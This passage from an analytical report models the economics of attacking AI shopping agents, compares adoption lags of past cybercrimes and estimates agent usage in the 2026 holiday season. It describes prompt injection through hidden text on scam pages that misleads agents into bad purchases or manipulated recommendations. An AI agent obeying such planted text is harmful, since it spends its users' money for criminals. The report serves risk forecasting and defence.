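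Atomic's customers don't need to know how to write malware. Moonlock (2025), the security arm of the Mac software company MacPaw, reported that sellers provided customer support, tutorials and a control panel. It also reported that the price of an entry-level Mac stealer had dropped from $3,000 a month to $1,000. An earlier Sophos report found that Atomic's price had tripled within a year. The two figures may describe different products, but they would also fit a market in which demand first exceeded supply and then attracted competitors.

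Renting changes the break-even condition considerably. Criminals once had to build a tool, and might find out after months that it earned nothing. Now they can rent one for 1,000 dollars and stop after a month. If each infected Mac brings in 50 dollars, an invented figure, twenty victims cover the rent.

The trade in Mac stealers is now well established. Atomic accounted for nearly 40% of the macOS protection updates that Sophos issued in 2025, as TechRadar reported, and Flare's *The macOS Stealer Gold Rush* (2026) described a thriving business in Mac stealers on criminal forums. MacTech (2025) summarised Moonlock's conclusion as the Mac crime economy "rapidly catching up to Windows". Moonlock sells security software for Macs, so its conclusion deserves some caution. Part of its evidence is a 67% rise in variants of one type of malware, but criminals use automated tools to turn a single program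 into hundreds of variants, so the number of variants is a poor guide to the number of victims.

The Mac's market share grew over the same period, by 60% in three years according to an estimate cited in Objective-See's *The Mac Malware of 2025* (2026). Mac owners also became better targets in other ways. KELA's *The Rise of macOS Infostealers in 2025* notes that they tend to have higher incomes and more valuable accounts. Stealers can now also take cryptocurrency, which didn't exist when O'Donnell wrote and which no bank can recall. One can't cleanly separate these causes, but by some measures Macs had more than a tenth of the market ten years before criminals could easily rent a stealer, so a large share alone was not enough.

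### Why attackers keep their old tools

Criminals are slow to change tools even when the target stays the same. Allodi, Massacci and Williams use their work-averse attacker model to estimate how long criminals wait before building a new exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break in.

In the model, an attacker starts with one exploit that works on some number of machines. Owners gradually install fixes, so after a time t the number still open to attack is

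N × θ × e^(−λt)

where N is the number of machines, θ the share with the flaw and λ the speed at which owners fix it. (This N counts machines, not visits.) The old exploit therefore earns less each month, but it costs almost nothing to keep using, because software can disguise it from antivirus in minutes. The attacker waits longer the more a new exploit costs, and moves sooner if it earns more per machine or reaches machines that the old one can't. A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches no new machines, so the attacker rarely has a reason to build one. With ordinary assumptions about how much people prefer money now to money later, Allodi and colleagues put the wait at no less than about 100 to 400 days.

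They tested this on records Symantec gathered from more than a million computers. Using data collected in July 2013, they compared pairs of attacks on similar machines, about 2.3 million observations, and checked whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first. If the attacks were less than about 800 days apart, the second was more likely to use the old flaw than a new one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same flaw.

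The records include attempts that Symantec's software blocked, so they show which attacks criminals kept trying but not which ones still worked. The statistical model also explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines an attack reached. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that something other than reluctance to work could explain the delays. Perhaps only a few people can write reliable exploits, or attackers struggle to find suppliers for the parts they need.

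One exception in the data matters more for AI agents than the average delay. Attackers exploited two different flaws in version 7 of Internet Explorer, although the model predicts that they wouldn't bother with a second. The researchers found from the published code that the second exploit was essentially the first with some parts rearranged and the variables renamed. It took almost no work to make, so attackers had no reason to wait. Similarly, an attacker who already runs a scam page can add a paragraph aimed at AI agents with little extra work, and so has little reason to wait.

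In the model, criminals also have a reason to delay that is unrelated to cost, because a new exploit is most attractive when it reaches victims the old one can't. Someone who uses a shopping agent still reads text messages, so a fake parcel notice still reaches them. Agents become a more valuable target as people stop handling their own email and shopping, because the old scams then reach fewer people directly.

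### The share of agents that would justify a switch

O'Donnell could leave value out of his threshold because he assumed all computers were worth the same. He told Computerwoche in 2011 that this was unlikely to hold for phones, and that the difference in value would strongly affect when attackers moved. Agents and people differ in value too, so the formula needs to keep v.

Take a criminal whose page gets visits from both people and agents, and who can attack only one of them. Let q1 be the chance that an attack on a person succeeds, and v1 the money the criminal keeps when it does (gk in the break-even condition). Let q2 and v2 be the same for agents. If agents make up a share a of the visitors, then an average visit brings in (1 − a) × q1v1 from the attack on people, or a × q2v2 from the attack on agents. The two are equal when

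a = q1v1 / (q1v1 + q2v2)

If q1 is 0.2, q2 is 1 and the values are equal, this gives O'Donnell's one sixth.

Suppose that 0.3% of people fall for the scam and each leaves the criminal 100 dollars, so a human visit is worth 30 cents on average. Suppose also that a successful attack on an agent leaves only 30 dollars. If agents fall for it 1% of the time, an agent's visit is also worth 30 cents, and agents would have to make up half of all visitors before the criminal earned as much from them as from people. If agents fall for it 10% of the time, an agent's visit is worth 3 dollars, and they would need to make up only about 9% of visitors. These values are all invented, and the table shows how much the required share of agents depends on them.

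| Agents that fall for the attack | Threshold if each leaves 30 dollars | Threshold if each leaves 5 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 86% |
| 3% | 25% | 67% |
| 10% | 9% | 38% |
| 30% | 3% | 17% |

Security tests usually report how often an attack misleads an agent. How much money the criminal can cash out matters just as much to the decision to switch, because q2 and v2 enter the formula only as a product. A bank that recovered five sixths of the stolen money would raise the threshold as much as a developer who cut the attack's success rate to one sixth.

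The formula also shows that where agents are rare, they are far from replacing people as a target. If one visitor in a thousand is an agent, an agent's visit has to be worth 999 times as much as a person's, or about 300 dollars in this example. An attack that nets 30 dollars per success could not reach that even if it always succeeded.

But the threshold applies to agents' share of the visitors a criminal can reach, which is F-Secure's point about routes. A page that compares dishwashers may get many agents while a celebrity gossip page gets almost none, and criminals can choose which to imitate. Agents could therefore pass the threshold on some kinds of page while still being a small minority of web visitors overall.

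Switching costs push the threshold up, and they do so most for small operations. If the criminal has to spend F once to build the new attack and expects N visits, the threshold becomes

a = (q1v1 + F/N) / (q1v1 + q2v2)

If agents fall for the attack 10% of the time and the new attack costs $500, the threshold rises from 9% to about 11% with 10,000 visits, and to 24% with only 1,000. A ready-made kit would help small criminals more than large ones, much as rented stealers did in Mac crime.

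### When one page can target both

Malware writers usually had to choose between Windows and the Mac, because a program written for Windows won't run on a Mac. But some avoided the choice well before Flashback. A Sophos researcher explained in eWeek's *Apple's Mac Isn't as Secure as Some Want Us to Believe* that the same web page infected Macs with the Jahlav Trojan and gave Windows users fake antivirus software. Once the gang had built the page and drawn visitors to it, Mac owners brought in extra income, so the Mac's market share hardly mattered.

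Web pages make this much easier with agents, because the criminal can leave the old scam in place for people and add hidden text for agents. The income from people then drops out of the comparison, and the addition pays if

a > F / (N × q2v2)

where F is now only the cost of the addition. Suppose it takes an afternoon's work, worth 60 dollars. If each agent's visit is worth 3 dollars, the addition pays for itself after 20 of them. On a page with 10,000 visitors that is a threshold of 0.2%, against the 9% that applied when the criminal had to give up one target for the other. On a page with a million visitors it is 0.002%. Even if agents fell for the attack only 1% of the time, 200 agent visits would cover the cost.

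Successful scammers also no longer have to give up the income that kept them in their old trade, because they can target agents alongside their existing victims. Those who already have a working scam page and a way to collect the money are in the best position to do this, since a newcomer has to pay for both from attacks on agents alone.

The threshold stays slightly above zero because the planted text could draw attention to the page. In the example, human visitors bring in about 3,000 dollars per 10,000 visits. If security software spotted the hidden text and got the page blocked a little sooner, costing the criminal 5% of that income, the loss would be 150 dollars. The planted text would then need about 70 agent visits, or 0.7% of the traffic, to pay for itself. A criminal whose scam on people is very profitable has the most to lose, and might keep planted text off the best pages and try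 it first on pages that already earn little.

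## How long did criminals take to attack earlier technologies?

Criminals took more than a decade to build a trade in Mac malware, but we can't tell from one case whether such a long wait is normal. The useful measure for a forecast is the adoption lag, the time from an attack's first public demonstration to its routine criminal use. The date of the first criminal attempt also helps, because criminals often tried an attack long before it became profitable.

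An attack counts as routine once many separate criminals make money from it. Nobody officially records when that happens, so each date is a judgement, and most could reasonably be two or three years earlier or later.

### Phishing before it was about money

Phishing began as a way for teenagers to get online for free. Rekouche (2011) gives a first-hand account in *Early Phishing*. In 1994 Rekouche was 16 and belonged to a small group of hackers on America Online (AOL), then a large American internet service. That summer a friend in the group explained how to pose as AOL staff and ask people for their passwords. The hackers worked in the New Member Lounge, the chat rooms where AOL put people during their first few logins. Many of their targets had been online for only a few minutes, so what Herley calls victim density was unusually high there.

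AOL charged $3.50 an hour, so a stolen account gave the thief free time online until its owner saw the bill. In January 1995 Rekouche released AOHell, a free program that sent the fake messages automatically and came with instructions for beginners. AOL usually cut attackers off within five minutes, but the program could reach 200 to 300 people in that time. People used it in thousands of attacks that year, and other programmers wrote hundreds of similar tools.

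So by 1995 phishers had free tools, plenty of victims and little risk of arrest, but by Rekouche's account organised criminals took up phishing for money only in the early 2000s. *Defending against Phishing Attacks* (2017) dates the first mass-mailed phishing to 2000 onwards. Until then most phishers did it for fun and to impress their friends. They also stole card numbers, but mainly to open accounts on other online services. They traded with each other by barter. *Exploring Historical and Emerging Phishing Techniques and Mitigating the Associated Security Risks* (2015) quotes an account of hackers who routinely swapped ten working AOL accounts for one piece of software.

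Rekouche doesn't explain why professional criminals arrived when they did, but the most likely reason is the spread of online banking and shopping. A bank password is much easier to turn into money than an AOL password was.

### Ransomware and the problem of getting paid

Ransomware locks a victim's files or computer and demands money to unlock them. In 1989, Joseph Popp sent the first example, the AIDS trojan, on floppy disks to people who had attended a World Health Organization conference on AIDS. It scrambled the names of their files and displayed instructions to send payment to a post office box in Panama. The British authorities arrested Popp. According to Young and Yung (2017), in *Cryptovirology*, the attack also failed technically, because anyone could extract the unscrambling key from the trojan.

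Young and Yung solved that problem in 1996, while studying how much damage malicious software could do. In their design, the attacker makes a pair of keys and puts only the public key into the virus. That key can lock but not unlock. The virus scrambles the files with a new random key, locks that key with the public one and erases the unlocked copy. The victim then has to send a payment and the locked key to the attacker, the only person who can unlock it. Young and Yung proposed payment in electronic money, which, as Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* points out, did not yet exist. When they lectured on the attack, some people insisted that no victim would ever pay.

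Criminals had this design for 17 years before CryptoLocker, and in the meantime they extorted money in other ways. Between 2007 and 2010 they profited from programs that blocked the screen. In 2012 they used the Reveton trojan to accuse people of crimes and demand a "fine", payable with an anonymous prepaid voucher and set at 200 dollars in the American version. CryptoLocker followed in 2013. It spread by email, encrypted its victims' files and demanded 400 dollars in Bitcoin, according to SpiderOak's *The History of Ransomware*. In 2017 Young and Yung cited an estimate of a billion dollars a year for the whole ransomware trade.

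Reveton collected ransoms in vouchers, so criminals did not need cryptocurrency, which usually gets the credit for ending the wait. The timing does fit, since Bitcoin appeared in 2009, but Bitcoin may have mattered more for the size of the ransom. A Hollywood hospital paid 17,000 dollars in bitcoin, 85 times Reveton's American fine, and few criminals would want to collect that much in vouchers. The targets had also changed since 1995, when Young and Yung began their work. People then went online by telephone for short periods, and many had never heard of the internet.

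Young and Yung also noticed that news coverage of attacks attracted more attackers, whose attacks led to more coverage. Stories of easy money had drawn newcomers into phishing in the same way.

### Phones and the six-dollar text message

According to Securelist, a group of virus writers called 29A created Cabir, the first smartphone worm (malware that copies itself from one device to another), in June 2004. Cabir spread over Bluetooth, the short-range radio link between phones, but did little else, and nobody could earn money from it.

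The first practical way to make money from attacking phones was the premium-rate text message. A phone owner who texts a premium-rate number pays several dollars, and part of that goes to whoever rents the number. In the spring of 2004, a doctored game called Mosquitos ran up these charges. In February 2006, Kaspersky recorded RedBrowser, a Trojan that sent text messages from ordinary phones as well as smartphones.

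Most of this crime stayed in Russia and its neighbours for years. Maslennikov (2010), in *Android SMS trojans*, attributes this to weak laws there that let people rent premium numbers anonymously. In 2009 Securelist called text messages effectively the only way for phone-malware writers to earn money illegally. The number of malware families that sent them had risen from two to 32 in three years. Criminals who didn't want to rent their own number could share one through a "partnership programme".

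The criminals therefore had a way to collect money before they had a big target. No operating system dominated phones in 2009, so they wrote their Trojans in a version of Java that ran on nearly all phones. Android then grew, and in August 2010 Kaspersky announced the first Android Trojan of this type, FakePlayer, in *First SMS Trojan detected for smartphones running Android*. FakePlayer posed as a media player and sent three text messages that cost about six dollars each.

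The way FakePlayer spread, by Maslennikov's account, is a precedent for web pages that treat AI agents differently from people. Pornography sites drew visitors from search engines, and their servers checked each visitor's device type. Computer users saw the ordinary site, Android users in Russia got a prompt to download FakePlayer, and people on older phones got a Java Trojan instead. The sites' owners kept their existing business and earned extra from the phones.

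Phone malware became routine in 2011. Kaspersky's *Mobile Malware Evolution, Part 5* (2012) counted 27 new variants in January of that year and 1,199 in December, of which 1,179 were for Android. By then, Android ran on 40% to 50% of smartphones. The number of variants is a poor measure of the number of victims, for phones as for Macs, but a rise this steep can't be due only to how variants were counted.

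*A Survey of Mobile Malware in the Wild* (Felt, Finifter and colleagues, 2011) examined 46 pieces of malware that spread between January 2009 and June 2011. Of these, 24 used premium numbers and only six seemed to be purely for amusement. None of the 24 ran on iPhones, which asked the owner to confirm every text message before sending it. Felt and colleagues thought this might partly explain why iPhones had so little malware. They argued that Android and Symbian, then Nokia's main smartphone system, could completely remove the incentive to use premium numbers by asking the owner before sending each premium message. Approval prompts on shopping agents work on the same principle.

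### Free tools for hijacking routers

Home routers, cameras and video recorders are small computers, and many left the factory with passwords such as "admin". A criminal who controls enough of them can flood a website with traffic until it fails, which is called a denial-of-service attack.

Trend Micro's *Into the Battlefield* begins its history with Hydra, a free program for infecting routers that appeared in 2008. In January 2009 a researcher discovered Psyb0t, which Seltzer's *The First Linux Botnet* (2009) reported as the first botnet designed for routers. According to *Embedded Malware*, by Čeleda, Krejčí and colleagues, Psyb0t's author wrote it to prove that the technique worked, claimed to have infected more than 80,000 devices and then shut it down. Before the shutdown, Psyb0t had hit at least one site with a denial-of-service attack.

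In December 2009, Čeleda and colleagues found a more serious successor, which they named Chuck Norris after a line in its code. Several people seemed to be running it. It got into routers by trying a few default passwords. It flooded websites and redirected people behind infected routers to a fake copy of Facebook, which offered them malware as a "new Facebook client".

So by the end of 2009, criminals had free code, an easy way to break into devices and a working example. Stratosphere IPS's *Timeline of IoT Malware* lists new malware for connected devices every year from 2008 to 2014. But attacks from such devices did not attract wide attention until Mirai in 2016.

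Antonakakis, April and colleagues found in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. It tried passwords from a list of only 62 combinations. In September 2016 it hit the security journalist Brian Krebs's website with one of the largest denial-of-service attacks on record. At the end of that month someone published Mirai's source code on a hacker forum, and rival operators were soon running their own versions. Over five months the researchers counted more than 15,000 attacks, many of them on game servers and other typical targets of "booter" services, which rent out denial-of-service attacks. Some operators attacked each other, and 26 of 93 groups of control servers were targets of a Mirai attack.

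Antonakakis and colleagues attribute Mirai's rise to fast scanning, the widespread use of default passwords and code simple enough to run on many kinds of device. Default passwords were an old problem, but Mirai was a better tool than earlier malware, and by 2016 there were probably far more devices to infect, and booter customers who would pay for the attacks. The eight-year gap between Hydra and Mirai suggests that free code alone wasn't enough.

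The starting date is debatable here too. Čeleda and colleagues mention a worm called Coldbot that used about 2,700 hijacked routers to hide its traffic in 2003. If we count from then, the wait was 13 years.

### Crimes that nobody had to demonstrate

Search-engine spam has no first demonstration to count from, because anyone who owned a website could see what to try. Full-text search engines for the web appeared around 1994. In their 1998 paper introducing Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page complained that companies already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit, and that people abused any text on a page that readers couldn't see. Sellers now try essentially the same thing on AI agents. The wait was at most about four years. Search-engine spammers needed no new way to turn the attack into money and no special tools, and they gave up no other income.

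British card thieves turned to online fraud when fraud in shops became harder. They used to copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card to use in shops. Chip cards are much harder to copy, and British shops had switched to chips and PINs by early 2006. According to British banks' figures, losses from cards used online, by phone or by post roughly doubled between 2004 and 2008. Thieves already knew how to use stolen card numbers online, so they could switch as soon as fraud in shops became difficult. Some of the rise would have happened anyway, because people were also buying more online.

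### Bluetooth worms stayed rare

Security researchers have predicted some attacks that criminals did not launch, or launched very late. Histories of cybercrime mostly cover crimes that happened, so someone choosing cases from them will conclude that criminals eventually use every demonstrated attack.

After Cabir, many experts expected worms to spread widely among phones. Kaspersky's *Mobile Virology* (2006) warned that a smartphone was at risk "in any crowded place", such as a cinema or an airport, and that outbreaks were growing quickly. Two months later, Scientific American's *Malware Goes Mobile* (2006) described researchers who took four infected phones into a basement bomb shelter to study them.

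The most careful forecast came from Wang, González and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses*. They used a phone company's billing records to simulate how worms would spread. A worm that travels by picture message can copy itself to every number in a phone's address book within two minutes, but it runs only on phones with the same operating system. If few phones have that system, most copies go to phones that can't run them, and the worm soon stops spreading. They calculated that large outbreaks would become possible once one system ran on about 9.5% of all phones. At the time, the leading system ran on about 3%.

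Android passed 9.5% market share within a few years, but the major outbreak didn't happen. *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) still reported no real outbreak, though it may have taken that claim from the 2009 paper.

Wang and colleagues' threshold may well be correct about how far a worm could spread, but they did not ask whether anyone would profit from spreading one. The version of FakePlayer on the pornography sites cost each victim 24 dollars without copying itself to anybody. Users were also an obstacle. According to Kaspersky's *Mobile Malware Evolution*, sceptics objected in 2006 that Cabir's victims had to consent three times and that hardly anyone used picture messages. O'Donnell's market-share formula for the Mac was similarly incomplete.

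### Contactless cards, after almost twenty years

For a long time, contactless-card skimming looked like another false alarm. By 2006 researchers had shown that a homemade reader could pick up a contactless credit card's details without the owner's knowledge. People bought shielded wallets, but criminals did little with the idea.

A thief who skims contactless cards in a crowd has to stand next to each victim, so the attack doesn't scale. It also yields little, because the card makes a one-time code for each payment and a recording of an old code is useless.

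Relay fraud avoids both problems. A malicious app on the victim's phone reads the card and relays its data live over the internet to a second phone, which an accomplice holds against a cash machine or shop terminal. The terminal is in effect exchanging data with the real card, so the payment goes through. Group-IB, a security company, described one case that took one 13-minute phone call. The caller posed as a bank employee, got the victim to install an app, and then asked the victim to hold the card against the phone and enter the PIN. During the same call, the thief took out a loan in the victim's name.

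In the first documented cases, in the Czech Republic in late 2023, criminals used a modified version of NFCGate, an open-source tool. Czech police arrested a 22-year-old in March 2024, and the gang stopped. But the malware reappeared elsewhere, and ESET, the security company that discovered it, went from detecting it about once a week to dozens of times a week. Group-IB cites ESET's count of a 35-fold rise in such attacks between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. It also cites Kaspersky, which blocked 35,600 attacks in the first four months of 2026, up from about 12,300 a year earlier.

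These are security companies' counts of attacks on their own customers' phones, and a 35-fold rise is easier from a tiny base. The known losses are modest. Group-IB linked at least $355,000 of fraud over ten months to one seller of payment terminals, and Fortune (2025) reported that thieves in Singapore took nearly $1 million in three months. Recorded Future (2025) found that gangs first get card details through phishing and malware, then send money mules to spend in shops, whereas Fortune described criminals who need only be within arm's reach.

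Relay fraud now looks routine or nearly so. ThaiCERT's *Android Users Warned of New “NFC Relay” Malware That Fakes Tap-to-Pay Transactions* (2025) reports that the security firm Zimperium had tracked more than 760 malicious apps of this type since April 2024. Criminals can also choose among tools. A gang in Brazil modified a legitimate payment app because that was cheaper than renting ready-made malware, according to Help Net Security's *NGate NFC malware targets Android users through trojanized payment app*. ESET thinks an AI system wrote the malicious code, according to its *New NGate hides in NFC payment app, possibly built with AI* (2026).

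Contactless fraud arrived late enough that a sensible forecaster in 2022 would have listed it among the scares that came to nothing. Thieves had found a version that worked from a distance, so it wasn't quite the crime that people had feared.

### Five lags and a median

The table compares the dates. The lag is the time from the first demonstration to routine use, except in the two cases that had no demonstration.

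| Attack | First demonstration | First criminal use | Routine use | Lag in years | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 1989 | 1989 | 2013 | 24 | Cash-out, and more computers online |
| Phishing for money | 1994 | 1994 | about 2001 | 7 | Cash-out: accounts with money in them |
| Phone malware | 2004 | 2006 | 2011 | 7 | Cash-out, then Android's growth |
| Contactless-card fraud | 2006 | 2023 | 2025 | 19 | Cash-out at a distance |
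| Botnets of connected devices | 2008 | 2009 | 2016 | 8 | More targets and a better tool |
| Search-engine spam | none | mid-1990s | by 1998 | at most 4, from the first search engines | Nothing was missing |
| Online card fraud after chip cards | none | before chip cards | by 2008 | about 4, from 2004 | Decline of the old scheme |
| Bluetooth phone worms | 2004 | none for profit | not by 2015 | more than 11 | Still waiting |

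For the five attacks that were demonstrated and later became routine, the lag ranges from 7 to 24 years, with a median of 8. The median depends heavily on which cases are included. Adding the Bluetooth worms to the five raises it to at least 9.5 years, and to 13.5 if they still have not become routine in 2026. Adding instead the two crimes that had no demonstration lowers it to 7. For the Mac, the lag would be 16 years, counting from the published flaws of 2007 to the rented malware of 2023.

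Five cases would be a very small sample even if they were random. In a random sample of five, the chance that all the lags fall on the same side of the true median is one in 16, so the whole range, from 7 to 24 years, would be roughly a 94% confidence interval for the median. There is little support for a narrower range. The sample is also biased towards attacks that eventually caused damage, because these cases are famous.

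Nobody keeps a list of demonstrated attacks that criminals ignored. Researchers present new attacks at security conferences every year, and Florêncio and Herley's work suggests that most never become common. If fewer than half do, the median wait across all demonstrated attacks is infinite, not 8 or 13.5 years. The table can suggest how long an attack takes to become common if it ever does, but not how likely that is.

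The causes in the last column are judgments made in hindsight, and several waits ended when two or three things changed at once. Still, cash-out appears as a cause in four of the five measured cases. Tools were available years before routine crime for money in three cases: AOHell was free in 1995, Young and Yung published their design in 1996, and Hydra was free in 2008. Cheap tools seem to help most once an attack already pays, as when the publication of Mirai's code brought in rival operators. A decline in the old scheme was decisive only for card fraud, where criminals already had everything else they needed.

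### Where AI agents fall in this range

Greshake and colleagues published their attack in February 2023, so by December 2026 the wait for routine attacks on agents had lasted three years and ten months. All five lags measured for earlier technologies were longer. Phishing, phone malware and router botnets had not become routine at that age either, so the shortage of profitable attacks on agents so far is weak evidence that they won't come.

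Early attempts by criminals are also weak evidence that routine crime is near. In four of the five cases, criminals first used the attack within two years of its demonstration, but the profits came years later. The planted pages that security companies have already found fit that pattern.

If agents were a sixth case of the same kind, the chance that their lag would be shorter than all five earlier lags would be one in six, which would put the chance of routine attacks before 2030 at about 17%. That estimate may be too low, because agents differ from the earlier targets in ways that could shorten the wait. For example, criminals in 1994 had no cryptocurrency, rented malware or language models to write their code.

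Attacks might also be arriving faster in general, but we can't tell from the table. An attack first demonstrated in 2016 can't have a completed lag of more than ten years by 2026. Recent successes therefore look quick because the slower ones from the same years haven't happened yet.

The length of the wait also depends on when we start counting. The chatbot that Greshake and colleagues attacked couldn't buy anything, and Guardio didn't test an agent that could complete a purchase until 2025. Counting from then, the wait has lasted less than two years. Ransomware became routine about four years after Bitcoin appeared. Phone malware took a little over a year from the first Android Trojan, and relay fraud took one to two years from the first Czech cases. Criminals therefore took between one and four years once the last thing they needed was available. A forecaster would have had trouble recognising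 it at the time, though, since ransomware's critics were still saying that nobody would pay.

Dishonest sellers' attempts to influence AI recommendations are more like search-engine spam, which took four years at most. By that measure, recommendation manipulation should already be common. Theft through agents could take until the 2030s without being slower than phishing or phone malware was.

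## How many agents are there to attack, and how much can they spend?

Several of the earlier crimes became routine only once criminals could reach enough people's money. In theft through AI agents, the potential victims are people whose agents can make payments. The thief's income also depends on how much each agent can spend before something stops it.

Roughly a billion people use chatbots, and perhaps half of them have an assistant that searches the live web. Far fewer have an agent that can act in their email or shopping accounts, and only some of those people let it pay without asking. News stories tend to count all these people together, which makes the target look far bigger than it is. A dishonest seller can profit from anyone whose assistant reads the web and recommends products. A thief can get an agent to hand over money only if it can pay and its user either lets it pay without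 asking or approves the wrong purchase.

### Millions of agents, most of them new

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Many of them only want help with a letter or homework, which doesn't require ChatGPT to open a web page.

Personal agents have a much smaller and newer audience. Meta launched Muse, its free agent, on September 8, 2026. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts a quarter of them used it every day and shopping was the most common use.

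Not everyone who sets up an agent uses it. A few weeks after Meta launched its agent Muse, just over 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week, according to internal Meta data cited in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The audience has grown since. Faisal (2026), in *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday*, put downloads at more than 20 million by the end of November, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced in December that the agent had reached the European Union.

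Until December, fewer people could use OpenAI's Dots because a personal account needed the $100-a-month plan. Forlini reported that when OpenAI brought Dots to the $20 plan, it also opened them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Companies on ChatGPT Enterprise get Dots by default, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, though many employees may never open one. At the September launch, Altman said to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday" (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026).

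Surveys can give a very different impression. Salesforce, a business software company, surveyed 501 Australians, and 37% said they had tried a personal AI agent (Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*). The Muse users Zuckerberg counted were all in North America, so many of the Australians were probably using the term loosely, perhaps for an ordinary chatbot.

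### What agents bought in the 2026 holiday season

The most widely quoted holiday figures come from Adobe, whose software tracks visits to American shopping sites. On Cyber Monday, AI services sent those sites 91% more visits than a year earlier and nearly 15 times as many as in 2024, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). These figures imply that visits grew almost eightfold from 2024 to 2025, so growth has slowed sharply. Salesforce measured lower US growth of 67% in late November, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026).

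But Adobe counts a visit when a consumer clicks on a link in an AI service, so these visitors are people, not agents that a thief could hijack. On Cyber Monday, they were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors and brought in about twice as much revenue per visit. Perhaps people who have already asked an AI for advice are simply closer to buying. Either way, sellers have a financial reason to seek recommendations from AI services, honestly or dishonestly.

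Forter, a fraud-prevention company, comes closer to measuring what a thief would want to know, because it counts only orders that an agent completes, from finding the product to paying. *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reported 197 times as many of these orders in the week of Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. Faisal had quoted a multiple of 115 from Forter for the same week. Such a large difference probably means that the base is very small.

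Forter also found 16 times as many agent orders at the end of November as in the first week of September. Muse did not exist in that first week, and Forter has detected its orders only since September 21, according to *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week* (Faisal, 2026). But Muse's launch explains only part of the growth. Muse placed 53% of agent orders in the week to November 28, so orders from all other agents still grew about sevenfold.

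Purchases by AI agents can grow from almost nothing and still be few. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, reported that agents placed only about one order in 6,150, although more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese article on American Black Friday spending, reported that agents placed 0.4% of online orders, or one in 250, and accounted for 0.2% of the money spent.

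Huxiu's two shares are inconsistent. Forter's average agent order was $218, against $98 for an ordinary one, so 0.4% of orders should account for about 0.9% of spending. The figures may come from different samples. Americans spent $13.1 billion online on Black Friday, according to Adobe. If the average ordinary order nationwide was $98, they placed about 134 million orders. The table shows what each published share would then imply.

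| Share that agents had | Agent orders on Black Friday | Money spent through agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order in 6,150 | 22,000 | $5 million |
| 0.2% of the money | 120,000 | $26 million |
| 0.4% of orders | 535,000 | $117 million |

We can't tell from Muse's user numbers which is right. If Muse placed 53% of these orders, and as many people used it that day as on a typical day in October, then between one user in 217 and one in nine bought something with it. Either could be true on the biggest shopping weekend of the year, though the low figure is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's statement that shopping is Muse's main use.

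Agents' share of page visits matters more to an attacker than their share of orders, but it is harder to measure. It may be higher, because agents may read many pages and then leave the purchase to the user. The invented example of a page where one visitor in a thousand is an agent lies between the two published shares of orders, so it is at least a reasonable order of magnitude for shops. Pages that few people use for shopping probably get fewer agents.

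Agents also mostly buy the way people do. Huxiu reports that more than 80% of agent orders go through a shop's ordinary web pages, and Forter found that 20% used a commerce protocol, a standard that lets an agent order directly from a shop's systems. An agent that uses a protocol might never open the shop's pages, but it could still read reviews elsewhere. Meta expects the market to move toward protocols, and Osmonbekov reports that Meta is developing one with partners including Shopify and Walmart. The number of visits that attackers can target could therefore grow more slowly than the number of agents.

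The market is also concentrated. HUMAN Security, another company that monitors web traffic, attributed about 70% of agent activity on retail sites to Muse (Prior (2026), in *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic*). Herley's work suggests that variety protects victims from attacks that cost something per target, but shopping agents have little variety. Planted text that misled Muse would work on most of the shopping agents now in use, though Meta could also protect most of them with a single fix.

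### Forecasts that count something else

Before the holidays, Salesforce forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide during Cyber Week, or 21% of the total, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) called these "AI-Driven Sales" in its headline. The 21% share is about a hundred times the 0.2% that Huxiu gives for purchases by agents in the US.

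The two measure different things. Salesforce's category seems to include any sale where an AI recommendation played a part, even if the shopper paid in the usual way. Salesforce also expected the total to grow by only 13% in a year, whereas a category made up mostly of agents' purchases would have grown far faster in 2026.

Salesforce sells AI agents to retailers, and the same forecast said that brands with shopping agents were growing much faster than brands without. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) put the recurring revenue of its agent and data products near $3.9 billion a year. Adobe also sells software for serving AI agents. *Adobe puts US online holiday spend at $275.1 billion, up 6.7%* (Rijo, 2026) reported Adobe's September forecast that visits from AI services would rise by 130% over the season. The rise on Cyber Monday was 91%.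 One day can't refute a forecast for a whole season, but one would expect a seller's forecast to be too high.

Forecasts for 2030 are larger still. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises retailers, estimated in October 2025 that agents could "orchestrate" up to a trillion dollars of American retail sales by then, including sales in which an agent helps but doesn't pay. The investment bank Morgan Stanley, whose clients invest in the companies concerned, expected shoppers who use agents to spend 190 to 385 billion dollars online in the US by 2030, or 10% to 20% of all US online spending. If agents account for 0.2% of online spending now, reaching 10% in four years would take a 50-fold increase, or growth of about 2.7 times every year. That is possible at the current pace, which was measured in a season when the main products had just launched.

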